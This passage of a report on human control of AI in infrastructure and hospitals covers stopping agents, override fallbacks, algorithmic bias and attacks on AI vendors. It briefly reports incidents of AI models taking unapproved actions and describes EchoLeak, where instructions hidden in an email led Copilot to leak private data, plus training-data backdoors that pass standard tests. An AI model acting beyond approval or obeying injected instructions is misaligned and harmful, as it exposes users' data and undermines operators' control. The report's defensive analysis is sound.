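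They also recommend an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them. For example, the distributor's warning messages to customers use the feeder scores. If the distributor disables the scores without knowing this, it may cut off power to thousands of people without warning them.

### Stopping AI agents

An AI system is harder to override when it is an agent, meaning software that carries out a series of actions by itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) states that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence.

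On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice on AI agents, after several incidents in which AI models took unapproved actions. The advice is for organisations in general, and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC recommends always running agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what they can reach. It also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, as Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports. Where a failure would be intolerable, it advises against relying only on the model's internal safeguards.

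According to DIGIT, the NCSC also wants an agent's instructions to specify when it should stop and ask for human approval. This is worth doing but much weaker than a sandbox, because it works only if the agent follows the instruction as intended. The NCSC warned that agents may interpret instructions in literal or unexpected ways.

Ending the agent's own program may not be enough to stop it. An opinion article in Gulf News reports the NCSC's advice that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the link between the agent and the computers that run its model. An operator using a vendor-hosted model can block that link without the vendor's help, because the connection passes through the operator's network.

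However, commands the agent has already sent may still take effect. The article's example is a payment that goes through after the agent has stopped. At the distributor, an agent might have scheduled ten feeders to open at 6:00. If the dispatcher stops the agent at 5:55, the switching software will still open them unless she also clears the schedule.

An operator can find such gaps with a "stand-down drill", which Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends. Staff order the agents to stop, then check that the agents have lost access to every system and have stopped all activity. The article, also an opinion piece, argues that agents that will work together should be tested together.

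According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for dealing with indecision is to pause the activity after its most severe alerts unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If the distributor adopted the same rule for its scores, the slowest permitted decision would bring the total to 10 + 30 + 2 = 42 minutes, still in time for feeder 37. But an agent that can open ten feeders in a second could do all its damage while staff were still investigating, so such an agent should be paused before the investigation begins.

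### The Boeing 737 MAX

An override can also fail because it takes away something people need. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The system at fault, MCAS, was conventional automation, not AI. It followed fixed rules to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser with electric switches on their control wheels. On both flights a single sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

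The pilots had two cutout switches that could stop the stabiliser's motor. On the previous generation of the 737, one switch cut off only the autopilot's trim and left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch cut off both kinds of trim. Pilots who stopped MCAS this way could trim only by turning a cockpit wheel by hand.

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that air forces on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They seem to have switched the power back on to regain electric trim. That also restored power to MCAS, which pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed.

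The pilots had full authority to override MCAS, and the switches did stop it. Their fallback, trimming by hand, failed because the aircraft was flying too fast. On the day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the same switches and landed safely after trimming by hand. An operator that tests its fallback only under easy conditions may therefore learn very little about whether it will work in an emergency.

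Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's eventual fix mostly changed the automation rather than the override. The new MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose is too high, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column.

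The distributor could make the same mistake as Boeing if the scores and the remote controls for its switches ran through one piece of software. Disabling the scores would then also disable remote switching, and a crew would have to drive to the substation. If the drive and the switching took 45 minutes instead of 2, the total would be 10 + 5 + 45 = 60 minutes, and the batteries would run out just as the power came back.

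### Embedded AI and lost skills

Some products do not work without their AI. Suppose a waterworks buys a pump controller with a built-in model that sets the motor's speed. If staff turn off the model, the controller reports a fault and stops the pump. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer should get to use the switch when AI is part of a larger product, but in this case neither could use it without stopping the pump.

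The waterworks can install a separate starter that bypasses the controller and runs the pump at one fixed speed. This wastes electricity, but the water keeps flowing. If a station has three pumps and two can meet normal demand, the waterworks could also fit the AI controller to only one pump and keep conventional controls on the others. Staff could then switch off the AI-controlled pump without customers noticing.

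It is best for operators to find out before buying an AI system whether they can override it without the vendor's help. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to provide a way to stop them safely, but that won't help with a controller that falls outside the Act or is already installed in a pumping station. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors whether a product can work without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. Staff can also test a spare unit by disconnecting the network cable, turning off the AI and checking whether the pump still responds. This is more reliable than asking, because a vendor may answer "yes" when only the display keeps working.

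Even a good bypass needs people who remember how to use it. CISA and its partners also warn about the loss of manual skills, but they cite no study that measures it, and the ISA briefing offers only a hypothetical example of an ambulance driver whose satellite navigation fails in an unfamiliar town. The risk is still plausible, and the time condition shows how it would do harm. If out-of-practice dispatchers need 25 minutes to decide and 30 to act, the total rises from 17 minutes to 65, even with the same equipment and procedures.

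CISA and its partners expect human oversight of AI to keep staff in training. That is probably true of dispatchers who work out their own answer before they look at the AI system's, but those who only approve recommendations don't practise working out the answer themselves. The distributor could instead hold a timed drill every few months, in which dispatchers use the rotation list to share out a simulated shortage without cutting power to any customer. If the drill takes 70 minutes, the distributor has no working override for a line like feeder 37, and it should stop cutting such feeders on the model's advice until its dispatchers are faster.

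## Bias that the operator can see but not correct

A dispatcher may act quickly enough to save a single feeder but can do little about a model that is slightly wrong about a whole district. Bias is systematic error that affects an identifiable group of people or a place. If a model's errors are random, a feeder that scores too low in January may score too high in February, and over the years the errors affect every street roughly equally. A biased model makes the same mistake about the same streets every time, so the harm accumulates there.

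An operator can often find a bias using only the model's scores and its own records, but removing it usually means changing the model, which the vendor controls.

### Why overriding single decisions is a poor remedy

Suppose 30 of the distributor's 120 feeders serve districts where few homes have smart meters, which report electricity use automatically. The model underestimates how much harm a power cut would do there, so it scores those feeders too low. In a year with ten shortages, the distributor makes 100 cuts. If the districts are otherwise alike, about 25 of those cuts should fall on the 30 feeders, but with the biased scores 50 do. Those feeders then lose power an average of 1.7 times each, compared with 0.6 times for the other 90.

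On any given evening, about five of the ten feeders on the list are poorly metered, which doesn't look unusual. Two or three of those five shouldn't be on the list, but the dispatcher can't tell which, and she has no time to check all ten by hand. If she relies on her own knowledge, she will probably remove the feeders that serve streets she knows, replacing the model's bias with her own.

Operators also can override a model only when it produces an output. A nurse can dismiss a false alarm, but a biased model often does harm by failing to flag people it should, which leaves her nothing to override. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge a model's scores across a population.

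### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case of such a bias involves a commercial algorithm that an American academic hospital used to pick patients for extra care. In a 2019 audit, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients with how ill the patients were. At the same score, the Black patients were sicker. The algorithm used health spending as a stand-in for illness, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients who are equally ill. According to industry estimates cited in the audit, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

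*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports the audit's estimate that, without the bias, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Staff would have had great difficulty noticing this from the list of selected patients, because Black patients were already over-represented on it. They made up 17.7% of those selected but only about 12% of the patients in the audit. Obermeyer's team found the bias against them because they had a measure of health that didn't depend on the score.

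An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the bias too. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. The vendor could truthfully have said that the model did what it was built to do. The fault was in the choice of what to predict, which a customer can't change by overriding scores.

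Obermeyer's team took their findings to the manufacturer, which reproduced them in its own national data. Together they tried a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, and it reduced the bias by 84%. However, a manufacturer may be less helpful to a small hospital with a complaint than to researchers about to publish in a leading journal. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the audit covered one algorithm at one medical centre, so it can't show how common such biases are, though the manufacturer's own check suggests that this bias was not limited to that centre.

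### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test on 38,455 hospitalisations. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the sick patient the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the alarm threshold they tested, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It therefore raised false alarms for roughly 240 patients for every 100 who had sepsis.

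This model was biased, not just inaccurate, because it did much worse in some places than in others. Its scores on the same measure ranged from 47% to 83% in outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. It was therefore fairly useful at some hospitals and no better than chance at others. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the model's coefficients as static, so a hospital with a bad result could move its alarm threshold or stop using the model, but could not retrain it.

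Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which it trains on each customer's past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It ranked a patient with sepsis above one without 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version at the same sites. They also checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures.

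The same score still means different things in different places. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the alarm had to sound at a score of 14 in Michigan but at 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. All four sites had trained the model on local data first, so the study can't show how the model performs without local training.

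Local training removed much of the problem, but hospitals had to wait for Epic to offer it. Many are still waiting or have chosen not to switch. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions without showing staff the results, but they couldn't because the hospitals depended on the alarms to care for patients. An operator can therefore test a model most cleanly before anyone relies on it.

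### How many hospitals look for bias

Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 national survey to find out how many hospitals test their predictive models. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that 65% of US hospitals used such models, and fewer than half of those had evaluated them for bias.

That figure seems to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, which draws on the same survey and the next year's, gives both counts:

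| Share of hospitals using predictive AI that tested | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| At least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| At least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |

The improvement came almost entirely from hospitals that already tested some models and began to test more. In 2024, another 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital tested for bias, which leaves only about 5% who said it didn't. The figures are also self-reported, so a hospital that compared alarm rates for men and women once, years ago, could truthfully say that it tests for bias.

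Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to report local testing than those that used models from their health record vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The hospitals best able to correct a bias are therefore also the most likely to look for one. Money and staff probably explain part of this, since hospitals with higher margins and those in larger groups also tested more. Buying from a vendor doesn't have to prevent testing, as customers of the leading record vendor were more likely to test locally than customers of other vendors.

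Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 69% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used predictive AI, and 74% of those had models from their record vendor. The 69% doesn't indicate a fall from 71% the year before, because the 2025 analysis counts "don't know" as a no and includes AI outside the record system. The analysis doesn't cover testing, so the survey's latest figures on bias are still those from 2024.

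### Correcting a model from outside

An operator that finds a bias can try to correct it by adjusting the model's inputs, its output scores, or the threshold for acting on those scores.

Correcting the inputs is the best option when they cause the bias. If the vendor's model scores a district too low because homes without smart meters send no readings, the distributor could fill the gaps with estimates from old electricity bills. This correction would probably still work if the scoring scale changed. But correcting inputs would not have fixed the cost-based score, because those spending records were accurate. The distributor would also need to test the estimates first, since the model may treat an estimate of monthly use as a live reading.

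Correcting thresholds or scores requires even less knowledge of the model. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro published a method that needs only the model's score, the person's group and the actual outcome for each past case. An operator can use these to calculate a separate threshold for each group without the model's weights, its training data or the vendor's permission.

The method can aim for either of two standards defined in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*. *Equal opportunity* means that the model catches the same share of real cases in every group. *Equalised odds* also requires the model to raise false alarms for the same share of people without the condition in every group.

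Suppose a sepsis alarm that sounds at a score of 60 catches 80% of men with sepsis but only 60% of women with sepsis, and sounds falsely for 10% of patients without sepsis of either sex. If the hospital lowers the threshold for women to 48, the alarm catches 80% of women with sepsis too, which satisfies equal opportunity. But it now sounds for 25% of women without sepsis, so it fails equalised odds, which also requires equal false alarm rates. The hospital can't make the scores more informative about women by adjusting them, so to equalise false alarms without missing more women, it would have to make the alarm worse for men, for instance by sounding some alarms at random. Few hospitals would accept that, and most would presumably settle for equal opportunity.

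Hardt and his co-authors see an advantage in this burden, because their standards shift it from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who then has a reason to improve a poor model. That works when the decision-maker owns the model. When a hospital uses a vendor's model, the hospital has to handle the extra false alarms, while the vendor, which could improve the model, has no new reason to.

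### The distributor's twelve points

The distributor can correct its feeder scores in a similar way. For a sample of feeders, its engineers use customer records to estimate by hand how much harm a power cut would do. On average, the vendor's scores match these estimates for well-metered feeders but are 12 points too low for poorly metered ones. The distributor adds 12 points to the score of every poorly metered feeder before its switching software picks the feeders with the lowest scores.

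Some months later, the vendor changes its scale, which halves every score. The table shows four feeders on an evening when the distributor has to cut two of them. For simplicity, the bias is the model's only error.

| Feeder | Smart meters | Actual harm, old scale | Vendor's score | Corrected score | Vendor's score after the update | Corrected score after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
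| 14 | Few | 30 | 18 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 52 | Many | 34 | 34 | 34 | 17 | 17 |
| 88 | Few | 40 | 28 | 40 | 14 | 26 |
| 101 | Many | 38 | 38 | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| **Feeders cut** | | **14 and 52** | **14 and 88** | **14 and 52** | **14 and 88** | **52 and 101** |

The correction leads the distributor to make the right choice instead of cutting feeder 88, where a cut does the most harm of the four. After the update, the bias is only 6 points on the new scale, so adding 12 overcorrects. The distributor then cuts two well-metered feeders and wrongly leaves feeder 14 on.

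Halving every score doesn't change their order, so a distributor that used the vendor's scores uncorrected would have been no worse off after the update. The update did harm only because the distributor's 12-point correction depended on a scale that the vendor can change. If the vendor had instead removed the bias and kept the old scale, the correction would have become a 12-point error in favour of the poorly metered districts.

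A daily check against stored cases would reveal either change, as long as some of the cases came from poorly metered districts. A contract that fixed the model version would give the distributor time to work out a new correction before the update took effect.

The operator could also use a correction that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If it ranks well-metered and poorly metered feeders separately and cuts the lowest-scoring one of each, it cuts the same two feeders, 14 and 52, before and after the update. On the whole grid, two or three of every ten cuts would come from the 30 poorly metered feeders, in line with their share of all feeders. This assumes that cuts do about equal harm in both kinds of district. If the poorly metered districts were mostly holiday homes left empty in winter, the fixed share would protect empty houses at the expense of occupied ones.

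### Where outside correction fails

Adding the same number to every score in a group doesn't change the order within it. Suppose the model scores one poorly metered feeder 20 points too low and another 4 points too low. Adding the average error of 12 to both leaves the first 8 points too low and the second 8 points too high. The districts as a group now get their fair share of cuts, but the wrong streets within them may still lose power. Better inputs might fix this, but otherwise the distributor needs a better model.

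The operator also has to know who belongs to which group. This is easy for the distributor, which has a list of its own meters, but hospitals often have gaps in this information. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the patient's race was unknown in 8% of encounters.

Bias is harder to measure in small groups. Only 32 of the 1,345 sepsis encounters in the Michigan study involved Asian patients. If the model caught 60% of such cases, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way, so the hospital could not tell a fair result from a serious bias. A small hospital might need decades to collect enough cases, and the vendor would have replaced the model several times by then. Only the vendor, or many hospitals together, could measure the error well enough to correct it.

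Any correction also goes out of date. The gap shrinks as the distributor installs smart meters, so a feeder that got its meters last year may no longer need any of the 12-point correction.

Separate thresholds may also be unlawful when the groups differ by race, sex or another trait that discrimination law protects. A hospital that sets the alarm threshold at 60 for White patients and 48 for Black patients is treating them differently by race, even if it aims to give both groups equally good care, and it needs legal advice first. The distributor is probably safer because discrimination law does not cover lacking a smart meter, though it should check whether those districts are also the poorer ones.

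Other distributors that use the same model probably have the same bias without knowing it. If they all complained, the vendor would have more reason to repair the model. But Crichton and colleagues found no clear channel through which infrastructure operators could tell each other about biased models, although established channels exist for cyberattacks. Participants in their workshop also disagreed about whether this sharing should be formal or informal.

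### The US rule on decision tools in health care

In the United States, a hospital is responsible for discrimination that results from its use of a tool, even if a vendor built the tool. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued this rule, section 92.210 of title 45 of the federal regulations, in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act. It applies to organisations that receive federal health funding, including almost every hospital. According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), it covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts and AI models.

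The rule, which the law firm Krieg DeVault reproduces in full, has three parts. A hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of such tools. It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The ban on discrimination took effect on 5 July 2024, and hospitals had to comply with the other two duties by 1 May 2025. The rule was still in the regulations in mid-July 2026.

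The duty to identify tools does not catch every biased tool. The cost-based score did not use race as an input, so a hospital that checked its tools for race would have missed the problem. The general ban still applies to such a tool, but it does not require the hospital to look for it.

Hospitals and other buyers of algorithms had objected that they should be able to rely on vendors. Epstein Becker Green's *HHS Extends the Antidiscrimination Provisions of the Affordable Care Act* reports that many commenters wanted software developers to deal with the issue, perhaps under Food and Drug Administration oversight. HHS kept the duty on users of every size but said it would consider a user's size and resources when judging whether its efforts were reasonable, so a rural hospital doesn't need the statistical expertise of a university hospital.

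The rule doesn't require a hospital to alter a tool. In a letter to users, HHS says it prescribes no particular steps for identifying risks. Among other things, HHS considers whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. According to National Law Review, that process may include asking the developer, reading medical journals, consulting medical associations and analysing complaints. A hospital that still used Epic's first sepsis model could therefore hardly claim it had no way to learn of the published tests.

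A hospital that asks a developer about a tool depends on the developer to answer. DLA Piper (2024) reports that HHS expected hospitals to benefit from a separate requirement on developers of certified health record software, which was intended to let customers learn whether a tool relies on race, sex or another protected trait. A hospital can use that information to decide which tools to examine, but not to determine whether their results are biased.

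The duty concerns how a hospital uses a tool, so a hospital can meet it without access to the model, much as a deployer can suspend a system under the EU AI Act even if it may not be able to repair it. The hospital can test the scores against its own records, press the vendor for a repair, and limit what staff do based on the scores in the meantime. If it finds that a sepsis model scores Black patients about 10 points too low, it could have a nurse examine every patient who scores between 50 and 59. This would catch many of the Black patients whose scores are too low, without setting a different threshold for patients by race. If 40 patients a day fall in that range and each examination takes 6 minutes, the hospital needs four extra hours of nursing a day until the vendor fixes the model.

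## Attacks on the model, the vendor or the update channel

A hospital can pay for extra examinations for weeks while its vendor corrects a biased model, because the bias does much the same harm every day. An attack is deliberate and often fast, and the attacker can choose the worst moment and change tactics when the operator reacts. If an attacker were lowering the scores of the poorly metered feeders, the distributor's 12-point correction would help only until the attacker noticed it and lowered the scores by another 12 points.

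Tuning a model during an attack can make things worse. If the vendor retrains it on recent records, the model may learn from false data that the attacker supplied, and the new version may overwrite traces that investigators need. The operator should first disable the AI system or isolate it by cutting its connections to everything else, and repairs can wait until someone knows what happened.

### What an attacker can change

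An attacker may send the model false readings or corrupt the data the vendor uses to train it. Someone with access to the vendor's systems may alter the finished model or an update. An attacker may also take over an account the vendor uses to reach its customers. The operator's position differs in each case.

| Attack | Who can notice | Who can repair | What the operator can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
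| False input data | The operator, by comparing the readings with an independent source | Whoever runs the source, often the operator | Block the source and use estimates, or disable the AI system |
| Poisoned training data | Mostly the vendor or the model's developer | The same company, by retraining on clean data | Limit what any output can do to the plant, or disable the AI system |
| Tampered model or update | The vendor, or an operator that can compare its copy with the vendor's original | The vendor, by supplying a clean version | Refuse the update or restore an earlier copy if the model runs on site; otherwise disable the AI system |
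| Compromised vendor account | Both companies, from their connection logs | The vendor in its own systems, the operator for the access it granted | Revoke the vendor's keys and cut the connection |

Poisoning the training data is probably the hardest of these attacks to detect. It can create a backdoor in the model, a hidden fault that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen. Thapa and colleagues warn that the model may pass standard tests if the test data doesn't include those conditions.

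A backdoor in the scoring model might respond to a pattern that occurs in one record in 100,000. The distributor's daily check with 50 stored cases could find it only if one of those cases contained the pattern. If the distributor used 50 new cases every day, it would test 18,250 in a year and have about a 17% chance of including the pattern at least once. Someone would then still have to recognise the score as wrong. Limiting the damage that any score can do is more useful, for instance with the wrapper that rejects a list containing feeders with medical equipment.

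Digital signatures help against tampering, but Thapa and colleagues point out that a signature establishes only where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it since it was signed. If an intruder changes the model before the vendor signs it, the signature will still be valid. The same update may also reach all 50 distributors that use the model, so they could all need their fallbacks on the same evening. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence so far of AI failures spreading between infrastructure operators in this way.

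### EchoLeak

Customers could do very little about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that uses a large language model to search a user's emails and documents. The security company Aim Security found that an attacker could hide instructions for Copilot in an ordinary-looking email. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the recipient did not have to open the email. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot found the email, followed the instructions and sent private information to the attacker.

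Aim discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which took five months to fix it, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, considered five months very long for such a flaw and attributed the delay partly to how new this kind of attack was.

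Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, which protected all customers at once, and told them they did not need to do anything. But Aim did not publish the flaw until Microsoft had fixed it, so for five months customers had no reason to switch Copilot off. The secrecy was defensible because an early announcement would also have informed attackers. Microsoft says the flaw affected no customers, but outsiders can hardly check this.

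Microsoft has handled later flaws in much the same way. Its notice *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, rates another flaw as critical and states that Microsoft has already dealt with it. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* uses the same wording. Microsoft publishes these notices for transparency, and they help customers judge how often a product has serious flaws, but they come too late to help anyone decide whether to keep using the product before Microsoft has dealt with the flaw.

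An operator can still reduce what an unknown flaw exposes. Gruss told Goldman that the basic fault is that AI agents process trusted instructions and untrusted data together. His company sells protection for such agents, so he has a commercial interest in warning about them, but Microsoft's own "critical" rating suggests he was not exaggerating much. CISA and its partners advise operators to avoid giving sensitive data to models hosted by other companies, and they count network diagrams and equipment inventories among the data attackers value most. The distributor, for example, can keep its switching plans where Copilot cannot read them, so that a flaw in Copilot does not leak them.

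### The stolen Drift tokens

Customers had more to do after the attack on Drift, an AI chat agent that the US company Salesloft supplies for business websites. Drift connects to a customer's other systems, such as its sales records in Salesforce, and stores tokens that let it access them without a password. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's code repository between March and June 2025 and then stole the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

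Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August the intruder used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. The theft affected hundreds of organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. The intruder also searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys to other systems.

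Several parties had to revoke Drift's access. On 20 August, twelve days after the theft began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens. Google revoked the tokens that linked Drift to its customers' email. Some customers had also connected Drift to other services with keys they managed themselves. Salesloft could not revoke those keys, so it told the customers to revoke them in each service. A customer without a list of its connections would have had to find them first.

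Salesloft also wrongly told customers at first that the theft affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also used email tokens, and told all Drift customers to treat every connected token as potentially compromised. Customers who believed Salesloft's first statement lost time. An infrastructure operator whose plant can run without a breached vendor's connections would do better to cut them all at the first report and restore them one by one.

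The theft was hard to notice because the tokens were valid. However, Drift normally connected from a known set of internet addresses, and Salesloft later told customers to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. An operator can set an alert for connections from unexpected addresses as soon as it connects a vendor's product.

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September to make it more secure and brought it back on 16 September. The vendor's own response therefore left customers without the service for eleven days, and some connections took longer to return.

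### The CrowdStrike update

A pushed update can cause great harm without any attacker. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, whose security software runs deep inside Windows computers, released a routine update to help detect new kinds of attack. It crashed the computers that received it, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024). Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. TechTarget reports that the crashes halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

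CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it, according to Converge Digest's *CrowdStrike cites errors with its QA process*. This protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they started, so they could not download a correction and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows installations to be online again. A vendor's quick correction may therefore not restore an operator's service quickly.

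Customers could already choose to run an older version of CrowdStrike's software, but that setting did not cover this type of update. Similarly, a contract that fixes the version of an AI model may leave the vendor free to change the filters, instructions or reference data around it, any of which can alter the results.

CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in batches and to give customers more control over delivery. If it had first sent the faulty update to 1% of those machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Like any delay to updates, releasing in batches means everyone else gets protection later.

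### The vendor's way in

Vendors need a channel for delivering fixes, and a small waterworks may have nobody who can install them by hand. But anyone who controls that channel, whether the vendor, an intruder or a government with power over the vendor, can also use it to do harm. CISA and its partners remind operators that a foreign company may have to follow its government's directions even against its customers' interests.

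In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, investigated this risk by testing two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL. It tested them inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. Ruter found that Yutong had direct access to its bus to update and diagnose the software, and that this access extended to the controls for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

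Ruter demonstrated a capability but did not report that Yutong had ever used it to stop a bus. The test also did not show that anyone could steer a bus remotely. Yutong replied that it follows the law wherever its buses run, stores their data encrypted in Frankfurt, uses the data only for maintenance and improvement, and lets nobody see it without the customer's permission. That is a fair answer to concerns about spying, but it barely addresses whether Yutong could stop a bus.

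Ruter responded by planning stricter purchasing requirements, firewalls under local control and a delay on incoming updates so that it could inspect them first. These measures are sensible for conventional software but would work less well for an AI model, because an inspector could learn little from its weights and would have to test it.

The evidence on solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for the grid, is more mixed. In May 2025 two people told Reuters that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including mobile radios, in some Chinese-made inverters and batteries. Such a device could bypass an operator's firewall. But the sources were anonymous, and they did not say how many products contained the devices or show that anyone had used them for an attack. China's embassy in Washington objected that the United States was stretching the idea of national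 security to smear Chinese achievements.

There is better evidence that outsiders could take over inverters without the maker's help. In March 2025 the security company Forescout published 46 flaws in products from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. The makers fixed the flaws, some of which could have let attackers control inverters. SMA is German, so buying from a friendly country doesn't remove this risk.

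In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere, and their screens displayed a message that owners could not use them there. Deye attributed this to an automatic check for devices outside their authorised region. The background was a commercial arrangement over who could sell the inverters, and there is no sign of sabotage. Owners lost the use of working panels, whether the command came from China or from software already in the device.

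None of these cases involved an AI model, but an AI product with a permanent update channel creates the same conflict. The operator can reduce the risk by opening the channel only when the vendor needs it. If the distributor's vendor needs two hours of maintenance access a month, the channel needs to be open only 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the time. Someone who steals the vendor's password cannot use it the rest of the time. Limited hours do not protect against a harmful update that arrives during an approved session, and they do little for a hosted model, which the vendor can change on its own servers at any time.

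### The override as a target

An attacker could exploit the controls that stop a harmful AI system, either by triggering them to shut off good scores during a shortage or by blocking them so that the dispatcher cannot reject bad scores. Thapa and colleagues distinguish nominal authority from effective control, and a dispatcher whose commands no longer reach the switches has only nominal authority.

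On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant in Poland, according to findings that the national response team, CERT Polska, published in January 2026. At the farms, they got in through internet-exposed remote-access devices that lacked multi-factor authentication, then damaged equipment that grid companies use to monitor and direct the farms. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies lost contact with them. The equipment was conventional, but an AI system that sent its commands through the same equipment would have been just as hard to overrule from the control room.

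The override therefore needs strong authentication (proof of who is giving a command) that still works in an emergency. If the dispatcher's login depends on an outside identity service, an attacker can lock her out by disabling that service. A physical security key that the distributor can check on its own network avoids this problem.

The distributor can also require more people for some commands than for others. One dispatcher should be able to take a single feeder off the list, because waiting for a colleague uses up time before the batteries fail. Turning the scores back on after a suspected attack is rarely urgent, so it can require two people. The rule for turning them all off is harder to set, because an attacker may want them off. If the distributor has a good fallback, it can let one person turn them off and immediately alert everyone else on duty.

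Denying the vendor access to the wrapper, the override and the accounts that control them is just as important. If the vendor's maintenance account can change the limits in the wrapper, an intruder who steals the account can remove the limits before altering the scores. CISA and its partners also want operators to approve any new remote connection and send it through their existing safeguards. One of these is a jump host, a guarded computer that every outside session must pass through. The distributor can end all vendor sessions there at once.

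Finally, the distributor needs logs that neither the vendor nor the AI system can change. The Drift intruder deleted the jobs that had run its searches, but Larsen and colleagues report that Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still look for signs of theft. CISA and its partners advise operators to give the AI system its own identity in the logs. If it shared an account with the dispatchers, nobody could tell whether a person or the AI system had opened a switch.

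### The distributor's first hour

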